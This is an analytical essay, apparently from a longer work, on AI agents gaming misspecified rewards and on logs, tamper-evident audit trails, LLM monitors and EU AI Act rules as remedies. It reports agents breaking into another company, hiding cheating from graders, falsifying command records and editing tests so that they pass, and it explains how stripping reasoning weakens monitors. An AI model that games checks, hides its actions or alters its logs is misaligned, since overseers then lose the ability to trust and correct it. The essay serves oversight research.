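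*Vingean uncertainty*, an essay named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, compares the chess program Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5 percent chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same chances. Your forecast of the next move is identical for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes an odd move, it is probably a good move for a reason you missed.

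Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. Even if that is right, people could still be confident about the overall result of those actions, as Deep Blue's programmers were confident that it would play chess well even though they couldn't predict its individual moves.

But their confidence depended on a correct objective. The rules of chess define a win completely, so a program that gets better at winning gets better at what its designers want. With a misspecified reward, the same reasoning only justifies confidence that the agent will score well. We can expect a strong agent to raise the average speed of traffic, but it may leave the cars on the ramp waiting forever. Pan and colleagues measured this effect and found that the more capable agent did more harm under their worst proxies. We also learn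 less from an odd action, which may score well whether it is a brilliant way to do the task or to avoid it.

Even a high score isn't certain outside training. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, a capable agent collected negative reward by following the wrong partner.

Harm is easier to limit when the agent has few ways to affect the world. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Agents that use computers have no such natural limit. Zarov and colleagues saw agents probe the underlying platform in 25 environments, for instance by trying to shut down the software that ran their commands. Each of the shutdown and tampering attempts they list ended only the agent's own session, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company. *Reward Hacking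 in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that learned cheating sometimes spreads to other misbehaviour, so the harm can extend beyond the original task.

### The case for foresight

Designers could avoid much of the surprise with ordinary care. The agent that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners was no smarter than its designers, and they could have noticed that the targets reappeared, so the argument about Deep Blue is no excuse for failures like that one.

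Task difficulty helps predict gaming, since agents cheat more on hard tasks, and especially on impossible ones. In July 2026, the activity of OpenAI's agents was also concentrated on tasks they hadn't solved. GPT-5's results on ImpossibleBench suggest that designers can expect less gaming if they check that every task has a solution and give agents a way to report any that don't.

The exploits themselves recur as well. Gui's coding agents searched a project's history for the official repair, and some of the environments in *Avalon-M1* had leaked repairs in just that way. An object that counts as equal to anything appears both in ImpossibleBench and among the three exploits that Beigi and colleagues studied. Zarov and colleagues sorted the reward problems in their 147 environments into a few classes:

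| Problem | Environments repaired |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages gave away answers or hidden test names | 60 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The agent could hand the work to an existing program | 15 |
| The agent could find the solution in files, project history or online | 14 |
| The reward favoured the wrong thing, such as more tool calls | 11 |
| The agent could store answers to the practice cases | 2 |

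The most common problem needs no ingenuity to find, and designers could check for most of the others with a standard list.

Designers can also try out deliberately stupid agents before training. In one environment, agents had to write a graphics driver, and 93 percent of the visible test cases for one function expected it to fail. A driver whose function always failed could earn most of the points, and this trick accounted for about 80 percent of each of the three best scores. The designers could have discovered this in minutes by submitting such a driver. Zarov and colleagues made a similar check on a cryptography task, and calculated that an agent that flipped a coin for every answer would score about 12,200, eight times as much as a partly working honest program.

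A more thorough approach is to have other agents attack the reward, as Bercovich and colleagues did. When designers haven't tried any of these methods, the gaming they call unpredictable is often gaming they didn't test for.

But careful testing also misses problems. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training and still made 305 fixes during it, across 114 of the software repositories that held the environments. Many of those fixes dealt with crashes and broken tasks rather than gaming, but the team first discovered many of the types of problem by reading what agents had done, and they call the policy "the most thorough auditor".

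Designers can usually predict that some gaming will occur and name several forms it is likely to take. They are much less likely to predict the particular exploit that gets past their checks. The harm is hardest to predict because it depends on the exploit, the agent's ability and what the agent has access to.

### Finding exploits nobody has predicted

Designers depend more on watching what agents do when they can foresee less of it. Zarov and colleagues checked the records of between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. Some checks looked for known tricks, such as reading the grader's files. Others didn't require the team to guess how an agent might cheat. For example, if many sessions ended with exactly the same score, the team suspected that a constant answer scored well. They also reconstructed the three best-scoring pieces of work in each environment and examined what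 each one did.

Observing an agent may not be enough to explain why it behaves as it does. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. One agent had trained only in mazes where a sand floor meant the reward was on the left and a grass floor meant it was on the right. The other had trained with every combination of floor and reward position. In mazes that kept the first agent's pairing, both agents found the reward at least 98 percent of the time.

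The researchers then placed the reward without regard to the floor. The second agent still found it 99.6 percent of the time, but the first found it only about half the time because it had been following the floor. The two agents would have looked equally good in records of the original mazes.

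## Why is recording agents' decisions proposed as a remedy?

Designers who can't predict which exploit an agent will find can still record what it does and look for the exploit afterwards. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Designers cannot write everything they want into a reward.
2. They cannot foresee or test for every exploit that results.
3. A record shows what an agent did in cases where its score does not.
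4. People who know what an agent did can hold someone responsible, repair the cause and limit the harm.

The first premise fails for chess, but it is true of most work that people would want to hand over to an agent.

Designers' lack of imagination is not the only reason for the second premise. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that people change agents after the developer has tested them. A user may train the model further, connect it to new tools, or run it inside software that helps it pursue longer goals. Problems can also occur before the finished model is tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. But Apollo concludes that outside testers should work inside the companies with the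 same access as employees, so its argument supports earlier testing at least as much as it supports recording agents' decisions.

The StarCraft and oscillator cases support the third premise, but a record holds only what somebody decided to keep. Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot log every unit of dirt it collects but record nothing about the bin because it seems unimportant. The log would show 42 units from a floor that had ten. A careful reader would realise that something was wrong but could not tell what. The designers' failure to foresee the trick would weaken the record as well as the reward.

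The fourth premise is the most demanding because it requires somebody to read the record, understand it and have the power to act on it.

### From flight recorders to agent logs

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and data on the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need these data to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establish who was accountable. They also thought the public was unlikely to trust robots without such a recorder.

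*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented case in which an elderly woman named Rose falls in her kitchen and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot's black box shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her home, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection, a request Rose presumably didn't understand. The box holds no record of the fall itself, because the robot needed the hub to detect one. Interviews reveal that a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, and they recommend a backup connection and alerts that go to an engineer instead of to Rose.

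The robot in this story has a sensible objective but broken equipment, so this is a malfunction, not specification gaming. In 2022 roboticists published a draft open standard for the black box, again to help people investigate accidents and near misses involving social robots.

Chan and colleagues extended the idea to software agents. They want "visibility", which they define as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Their three measures are activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers that mark an agent's outputs. Their main argument is that anyone who delegates work needs a way to check it, just as employers supervise staff, shareholders audit managers, and citizens can request government records. They cite design flaws and attacks by outsiders as reasons why agents may malfunction. They compare the options but do not call for anyone to adopt them immediately.

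In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. Their report has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and names auditability as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It bases these principles on agents' ability to act directly on the systems they connect to. The contributors wrote that preventing harm is no longer enough, given the growing number of incidents. This claim is close to the second premise. They also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that companies often skip testing they could do.

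METR made its own proposal on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. Investigators would check, among other things, whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

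Of these proposals, METR's comes closest to being based on the problem of misspecified rewards, because it includes training among the possible causes that investigators should look for. The others are based mainly on accountability, and their reasoning would apply just as well to an agent with a perfect reward and faulty hardware. Records that are good enough to establish who was responsible may not be good enough to find a flaw in a reward.

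### Can a record explain what an agent did?

The bin-tipping robot's log shows how often it opened its bin, but a reader would need the reward function to learn why. A reader who had only the log might suspect a faulty latch.

Chan and colleagues distinguish visibility from explainability, which is whether people can understand why a system produced a particular output. METR's list of what investigators would need also includes much more than a log. The table matches some of METR's questions with the kind of access that would help answer them.

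| Question | What would help answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and how did their reasoning develop? | Complete transcripts |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | Running the same models in similar situations |
| How often did similar incidents occur during training? | Searching the training data with an automatic classifier |
| Did a particular part of the training data cause the behaviour? | Training again without that part |

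A log of the incident is enough to answer only the first of these questions. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate log. An agent that deletes a file of its own commands may be hiding something, or it may be freeing space on a full disk. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. When researchers have investigated worrying behaviour further, they have mostly found benign explanations. The post calls this investigation "model forensics" and presents it as the step after someone catches the action.

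Most explanations of a learned agent's behaviour require a record of its decisions, but the record is rarely enough. Aircraft crash investigators also need more than the flight record, so they interview witnesses and read maintenance procedures. A learned agent differs from an aircraft in that its behaviour comes from a training process that may have ended months before the log begins.

### Can a record show who is responsible?

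Investigators have to know whose agent acted before they can hold anyone responsible. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an identifier to each of an agent's important outputs, such as a purchase, to link it to the agent, its user, its developer and the company running it. If people reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could look up the identifier and ask the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

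Without an identifier, outsiders may have little evidence of which agent did something or who ran it. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects agent activity that people have noticed on the public internet. One post from October 2026 describes what may be an agent searching five archives of historical newspapers, and lists its model and operator as unknown. Outsiders can sometimes trace an agent, though, and another post from the same day names the models that tried to get past websites' restrictions during benchmark runs. The company running an agent would usually know more from its own logs, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home may keep no logs.

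Knowing which agent acted doesn't settle which person is to blame. When an agent games its reward, one person may have written the reward, another may have chosen the training tasks, and a third may have given the agent access to the internet. A log of the agent's actions includes the user's request but none of these decisions, so it can make the user look more responsible than they were. Winfield and colleagues mention research on "moral crumple zones", where human operators take the blame for failures that they could not fully control.

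Making companies liable would avoid some of this difficulty. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. Under such a rule, a victim would not have to find the employee who chose the wrong reward, but would still have to link the harm to the company's agent, and a log can help with that.

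### Can a record deter an agent?

Employees who know that a manager may read the records have a reason to behave, because the manager can fire them. A camera above the bin gives no such reason to a cleaning robot that has learned to raise its dirt count by tipping out dirt and collecting it again. If the robot's owners never use the footage in training, its policy and reward stay the same, so it keeps tipping out the dirt.

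The camera affects the robot only if somebody uses the film to change its training. A reviewer could deduct points whenever the film shows the robot emptying its bin onto the floor. But the film is then part of the reward, and a robot that empties its bin out of the camera's view will score better than one that stops emptying it. The digital organisms that replicated slowly only in the test environment evolved under much the same pressure.

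A language-model agent can also respond to a record through its reasoning, the text it writes before acting. Its instructions may mention that people will review its work, or it may infer this from its surroundings. It might then do the task honestly, or it might look for a way to avoid getting caught.

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They write that the agents were concerned that the automatic scorer might identify their cheating, so they tried to learn more about it: "The goal wasn't just to cheat, but to hide it." If that reading is right, the prospect of detection changed what the agents did but didn't stop them from cheating. A single incident can't show how often the same prospect keeps other agents honest, because nobody hears about the cases where it does.

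Deterrence works better on the people who build agents than on the agents themselves. A company that expects to pay for the harm its agents cause has a reason to check the rewards it trains them with, and it can't easily deny what its own logs contain. But expecting to pay also gives it a reason to keep fewer logs.

### Can a record help people correct an agent?

Of the uses for records, correction has the best evidence from learned agents. Zarov and colleagues, for example, relied on session records to repair their environments during training. Correction is also easier for developers than for managers, because developers can retrain a model once and replace every copy they run, whereas a manager has to retrain each employee.

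After release, the main difficulty in supervising an agent is its speed. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent may take several consequential actions before a person notices the first one. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. Krishnan reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents take so many actions so quickly that people often cannot supervise them in detail. Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

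Chan and colleagues treat live monitoring as a separate measure from logging, because a log read a week later can't stop an action. A monitor could pause a suspicious payment until the user confirms it, as banks do. But it can act only on problems it can recognise immediately, such as an agent using a tool without permission. Logs help with problems the monitor would miss, because people who study them can find new kinds of misbehaviour and add them to what the monitor looks for. This is the most convincing role for a record when the exploit is unforeseen, since it may protect later victims, though it can't help the first.

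Some harm is visible only across many records. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire, with the goal of finding people who will contribute most to the company in the long run. If the agent is biased against some group, each decision may look reasonable on its own, and the worst effects may appear only when somebody compares many companies that use such agents. Investigators would need logs from all of those companies, possibly long after the original agents had stopped running.

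Such extensive logs reduce privacy. Chan and colleagues point out that information about an agent may amount to information about its user if agents do much of what people now do themselves. Some providers already promise business customers that they will not log a model's inputs or outputs. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting less from agents that do low-risk work and limiting who can see the details, but a strange exploit in a low-risk task would then leave little evidence.

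### How far does the comparison with aviation hold?

Investigators examined air accidents long before airliners carried flight recorders. Winfield and colleagues note that the first national agency for this work dates from 1915. Recorders became useful because investigators were already working to find out what had happened, and because manufacturers and airlines changed other aircraft in response to what they found.

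In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can compel people to hand over evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Arnold and Llerena argue that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do the same for AI. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident depended on OpenAI's consent. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to one week of activity. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Hawley complained that the investigators also couldn't query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. METR had listed running the models as part of the access a thorough investigation needs.

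Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that this is voluntary, and that Anthropic will pay its first such evaluator, Accenture, already a commercial partner. This arrangement differs from aviation, where an airline doesn't choose who investigates its crashes.

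Aviation also separates learning from blame. Winfield and colleagues explain that information from a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or sue organisations. Airlines and hospitals follow a similar rule in their internal investigations so that staff will speak openly. In contrast, the original case for the ethical black box rests partly on establishing responsibility, and Hawley wants companies to pay. A company that fears a lawsuit may share less of what its engineers need to learn from, so attributing blame can conflict with correcting errors.

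Much of what these industries learn comes from minor incidents. Staff in England's National Health Service report over two million safety incidents a year, and about 50,000 of these cause moderate or severe harm or death, according to Winfield and colleagues. METR's report on four AI companies collected 44 incidents. The two figures cover very different activities, but they suggest that AI developers would need much more routine reporting before they could learn from incidents as hospitals do.

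A crash is also hard to miss, whereas a gamed task ends with a good score and may give nobody a reason to look at the log. This affects how long a recorder needs to keep its data. A flight recorder typically stores the last 17 to 25 hours and overwrites anything older, and the ethical black box that Winfield and colleagues describe would also save only recent data. That is enough when investigators know at once that something has gone wrong. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's agents broke through one system after another for two months without anyone realising what they were doing, so a 25-hour recorder would have overwritten nearly all the evidence.

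The comparison is weakest when an agent can gain from a false record. A flight recorder is built to survive a crash, but it does not need protection against the aircraft falsifying its readings. METR found that OpenAI's agents had explored ways to change or hide the records of their actions. MeriTalk reports that in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had made it look as though they had run different commands from the ones they ran. METR described the falsification it found as small in scale, but argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

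The records can still be useful while agents are bad at hiding what they do. Earlier in the year, METR judged that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation from a company that was actively investigating, according to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026). METR warned that this could change quickly. METR also assumed that the company was already investigating, but OpenAI's agents went undetected for weeks partly because nobody had realised there was anything to investigate.

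## What must a record contain, and what does the law require?

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a function that should take 10 percent off the price of an order. For an order of 100 euros the function returns 100, and one of the project's 12 tests fails because it expects 90. Many testing tools have a command that programmers use after a deliberate change to replace the stored expected results with the program's current output. The agent runs this command. The test now expects 100, and all 12 tests pass.

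A full record of the run would have six layers:

| Layer | What it holds for this run |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | A request to fix the discount so that the tests pass; a reply that the discount is fixed and all tests pass |
| Tool calls, with parameters and results | Runs the tests (11 of 12 pass), opens the function, runs the refresh command, runs the tests again (12 of 12 pass) |
| Changes outside the agent | Discount function unchanged; expected price in one test changed from 90 to 100 |
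| Chain of thought | "The stored results are probably out of date" |
| Grader's inputs and verdict | The edited tests; 12 of 12 pass; full reward |
| Versions | The exact model, agent software and testing tool |

### What each layer adds

The request and the reply alone would look like an ordinary repair, but a reader still needs them to know what the company asked for. If the company had just abolished the discount and asked the agent to update the tests, running the command would have been right.

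A list of tool names would add little, since the agent used the same terminal for almost everything. The parameters show that it ran the refresh command, and the results show that a test failed before the command and passed after it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers record what an agent tried to do with each tool, what the tool returned, and the tool's state before, during and after use. It also recommends keeping logs from the scaffolding, the software that passes text between the model and its tools. An agent may leave a bug in place because the scaffolding never showed it all the error messages, and without the scaffolding's log a reader could mistake that for gaming.

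The refresh command can rewrite hundreds of expected results at once, and the tool call doesn't show which ones. Comparing the files before and after the run shows that the agent changed an expected result from 90 to 100 and did not change the discount function. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the record, and a transcript can be insufficient without it.

The chain of thought helps explain why the agent ran the command. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed that it planned to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests. In the discount example, the agent's remark about outdated results suggests a bad guess. A remark that refreshing the results was the quickest way to get a pass would have suggested a learned shortcut. The run counts as gaming either way, because the definition doesn't depend on motive. But the remedy might differ, with a bad guess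 calling for clearer instructions and a learned shortcut for a change in training. The written reasoning isn't always the reasoning that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking can lead it to hide the behaviour.

Without the grader's layer, we would know that the agent edited a test but not whether the edit helped it pass. A careful grader would restore the original tests before running them, and the agent would then fail one. In this run the grader used the edited tests, so if the run was part of training, the agent earned reward for the edit. Ezell and colleagues don't list a grader among the things to record, presumably because they are concerned with agents in use, which often have no grader. They do recommend keeping the logs of every model in a system, including a model that evaluates another's responses.

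Recording the agent's version lets investigators check whether the behaviour began with an update. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. The company concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. To investigate such a case, people need a log of changes to the training data, the feedback and the scaffolding. To run the agent again under the same conditions, they also need settings such as the random seed.

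### What an investigator can reach

Nobody outside the companies involved could collect all six layers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that an investigator's access should determine how they investigate and how confident they can be in their conclusions. AI forensics here means investigating an AI system after an incident, with evidence good enough to withstand a challenge in court or before a regulator.

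They illustrate this with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate:

| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Full, including weights and training data | Links the behaviour to poisoned training examples | High |
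| The firm | Partial: prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and logs | A suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the checks on transactions ran as configured | Medium |
| A regulator | Inputs and outputs only | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but the cause could be the model or its inputs | Low |

The same division would apply to the discount example. The company using the agent could prove that the agent had edited the test, but only the developer could check whether training had rewarded similar edits. An outsider who saw only the finished program could discover that the discount was still missing.

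Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of possible causes is mostly attacks, such as poisoned data and malicious instructions hidden in a document. It doesn't include a misspecified reward. Specification gaming would have to go under their heading for a model that works as built but does harm without being attacked, so an investigator who followed the list might never ask to see the reward.

Evidence also disappears at different speeds. The model's working memory may be overwritten within a single request, and the full text it received is usually lost afterwards unless someone logged it. Training data and weights last much longer, but they usually stay with the developer. The people an incident affects first are therefore often the least able to obtain the evidence that would explain it.

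An investigator without access to the model may be examining the wrong version, because the developer can update it without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it. They list this as an open problem, and they present their own procedure as a first attempt that nobody has yet evaluated on a collection of real investigations.

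### Protecting the record

METR found altered transcripts in July 2026, so developers can't assume an agent will leave its own log alone. The best protection is to have a separate program write the log somewhere the agent has no permission to change. This program can sit between the agent and its tools and record each request before passing it on.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder of this kind. It captures the calls an agent sends to models and other services instead of relying on what the agent's software reports. Seyedkazemi Ardebili wrote the recorder himself, and the paper contains no new experiments. By default, the agent keeps working when the recorder hits an error, which can leave a gap in the log. A stricter recorder could stop the agent until the log worked again, but then every fault would interrupt the agent's work.

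Hash chaining makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash stored in entry N = SHA-256(entry N − 1)

Suppose entry 7 records the refresh command, and someone changes it to "read the test file". The altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in entry 8. The person could correct that hash, but that changes entry 8, which then no longer matches the hash in entry 9, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash. To detect that, a company can keep a copy of the final hash in a separate system that the person cannot alter.

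But hash chaining doesn't show that an entry was true when it was written. If an agent writes its own log and claims to have run tests it never ran, the hashes protect the false entry as well as they would a true one. They also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format with both hash chaining and independent recording. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft has no official standing, expires in February 2027, and, according to its cover note, may be cited only as "work in progress".

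Sharif recommends that a component separate from the agent write the entries, except at the lowest levels of trust. For high-risk systems, this component would have to write an entry before the agent moves money, delegates to another agent or changes anything outside itself. An entry written beforehand can show that a check took place in time to stop the action.

The draft would be a poor tool for finding specification gaming. To protect privacy, it forbids logging raw inputs and outputs. The log instead stores hashes of them, of tool parameters and, optionally, of the agent's reasoning. A hash can be used to check a text that someone already has, but not to recover a missing one. In the discount example, the log would show that the agent used the terminal and that the outcome was "success". Investigators could read the actual commands only if the company kept them in a separate system, which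 the draft permits.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act deal directly with logs for systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires such a system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must help people monitor it once it is on the market and in use.

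Article 12 doesn't prescribe a format, and it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the results.

It doesn't set a retention period either. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Article 19 puts a matching duty to keep logs on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it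 under their own name.

Most high-risk systems fall under one of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the ones businesses meet most often are hiring, education, credit scoring, access to essential services and biometric identification, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations*. Annex I concerns products already subject to EU safety law, where the AI may serve as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from July of that year, narrows that term. Software that only improves performance or convenience doesn't count as a safety component merely because it is built into a regulated product, so the program that decides where a cleaning robot vacuums probably wouldn't count.

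The same law postponed the duties. The logging requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason for changing the rules.

ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, was still unfinished in May 2026. Sharif claims that his format would meet its requirements, but he describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. His account of the law is also unreliable. He gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty, although he dated his draft six weeks after the Omnibus. He also attributes to Article 12 a requirement to follow recognised standards, but the Commission's text contains no such requirement.

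### Would the required logs capture gaming?

The records required by the three articles would capture some specification gaming, but mostly by accident, since none of the articles mentions rewards or graders. A coding agent that repairs an online shop would normally fall outside both annexes. A deployer's duties begin only when it uses a system, and much of the documented gaming happened earlier, in training or testing.

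The Act's duties apply to hiring. Suppose a company rewards a screening agent for the share of its shortlisted applicants who receive a job offer. The agent can raise that share by shortlisting one obvious candidate for each post and rejecting everyone else. The logs would probably include these rejections, because unfair treatment of applicants is the kind of risk the Act is meant to address. But each rejection would look ordinary, and the logs wouldn't have to include the reward that explains the rejections. A deployer that deleted its logs after six months would also lose half the evidence if the pattern took a year of hiring to show.

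Some engineers interpret Article 12 more broadly. The aai-institute's guide *Record-Keeping* recommends logging the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and keeping enough information about training to trace a problem back to the data and reconstruct how the model was made. A company that did all this would have a much better chance of finding a faulty reward, but the wording of Article 12 doesn't clearly require it. The technical documentation that Article 18 requires may be a more likely place to find a description of the reward, if the provider included one.

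Ezell and colleagues note that the Act separately requires providers of AI systems with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. This duty could apply to the developer of a powerful coding agent even if the agent isn't high-risk. But a provider can report an incident only after someone has recognised it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect the logging rules to help investigators with partial access, whose main difficulty is often that no logs exist. That seems right, and the rules would also help with specification gaming, provided the logs contain more than the required minimum.

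### What recording costs

Text logs are easier to store than to read. Sharif recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes per entry. At that size, one entry for each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face break-in would take up about 1.1 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Reading them at ten seconds per entry would take a person about 49 hours. Copies of the files and databases before and after each run would take up far more space than the logs.

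Most of what a company stores will also be uneventful. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Privacy limits how long companies can keep logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs, and that developers keep complete ones for investigators who ask. They propose a standard retention period that is extended when an incident needs investigation, and a longer one from the start for risky uses such as financial decisions.

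In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under such rules, a provider would delete the logs of a gamed task after a month if nobody flagged it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible when a provider has agreed to store nothing, and they suggest restricting which customers qualify for such agreements.

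People may also have a legal right to have their data erased. Sharif's draft would replace a deleted entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the hash of the original entry but not its contents. Later readers could see that an entry had existed and why someone deleted it, but they couldn't recover what the agent had done.

Companies also want to protect their models and training methods. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access for investigators, for example on the company's premises. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let companies keep the contents of some records confidential, but never their existence. They mean records of human decisions, including which training environments a company filtered. An agent's own log contains none of these decisions.

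A record of the grader's inputs also needs to be kept from the agent, because the record contains the hidden tests. Gui's coding agents searched the whole disk for existing answers, so an agent that can read the grader's log may find answers there even if it can't edit the log.

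## Can a monitor recognise gaming from the record?

Anyone who reads the full record of the discount repair can find the edited test. But a company whose agents produce 100,000 such records can't have people read them all. It needs a monitor to pick out the ones worth reading, and that monitor is usually another language model.

### How a monitor scores a transcript

The monitor reads its instructions, the agent's task and the transcript, then scores how suspicious the run looks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) had each monitor explain its judgement and give a probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100. These scores may not be accurate probabilities. For example, only half the runs rated 90 might involve gaming. The operator therefore picks a threshold and flags every run that scores above it.

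Suppose a monitor gives two gaming runs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest runs scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.45, it flags one of the two gaming runs and one of the three honest ones. These shares, 1/2 and 1/3, are its true-positive and false-positive rates. With a threshold of 0.15, it would flag both gaming runs but also two of the three honest ones.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the monitor's performance across all possible thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen gaming run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run. The example has six such pairs, and the gaming run scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

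### Detection with and without the agent's reasoning

Bercovich and colleagues collected 3,632 exploits by telling agents to cheat. They then used GPT-5.4 as a monitor to score the exploits alongside 2,352 honest runs. They prepared three versions of each exploit transcript.

| Version of the exploit transcript | AUC | Exploits caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
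| Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUC falls by only 0.05, but the monitor catches little more than half as many exploits. The AUC understates this loss because it also covers thresholds that few companies would use, where the monitor would flag 30 or 50 percent of honest runs.

Rewriting the reasoning made the most difference for exploits that resemble legitimate work, such as a crude method that happens to pass the tests. When only the actions remained, Gemini 3.1 Pro's exploits were the hardest to detect (AUC 0.88) and GPT-5.4's the easiest (0.95). Bercovich and colleagues attribute this to different styles of exploit, but the monitor was also GPT-5.4, which may have helped it detect that model's exploits.

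The figures for complete transcripts are probably too optimistic for ordinary work. These agents had been told to cheat, so they were likely to discuss it in their reasoning, and an agent that cheats unprompted may be less explicit. For the actions-only figures, Bercovich and colleagues removed the reasoning from the exploits but not from the honest runs, so the test doesn't show how many honest runs a monitor would flag if it couldn't see their reasoning either.

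### False alarms when gaming is rare

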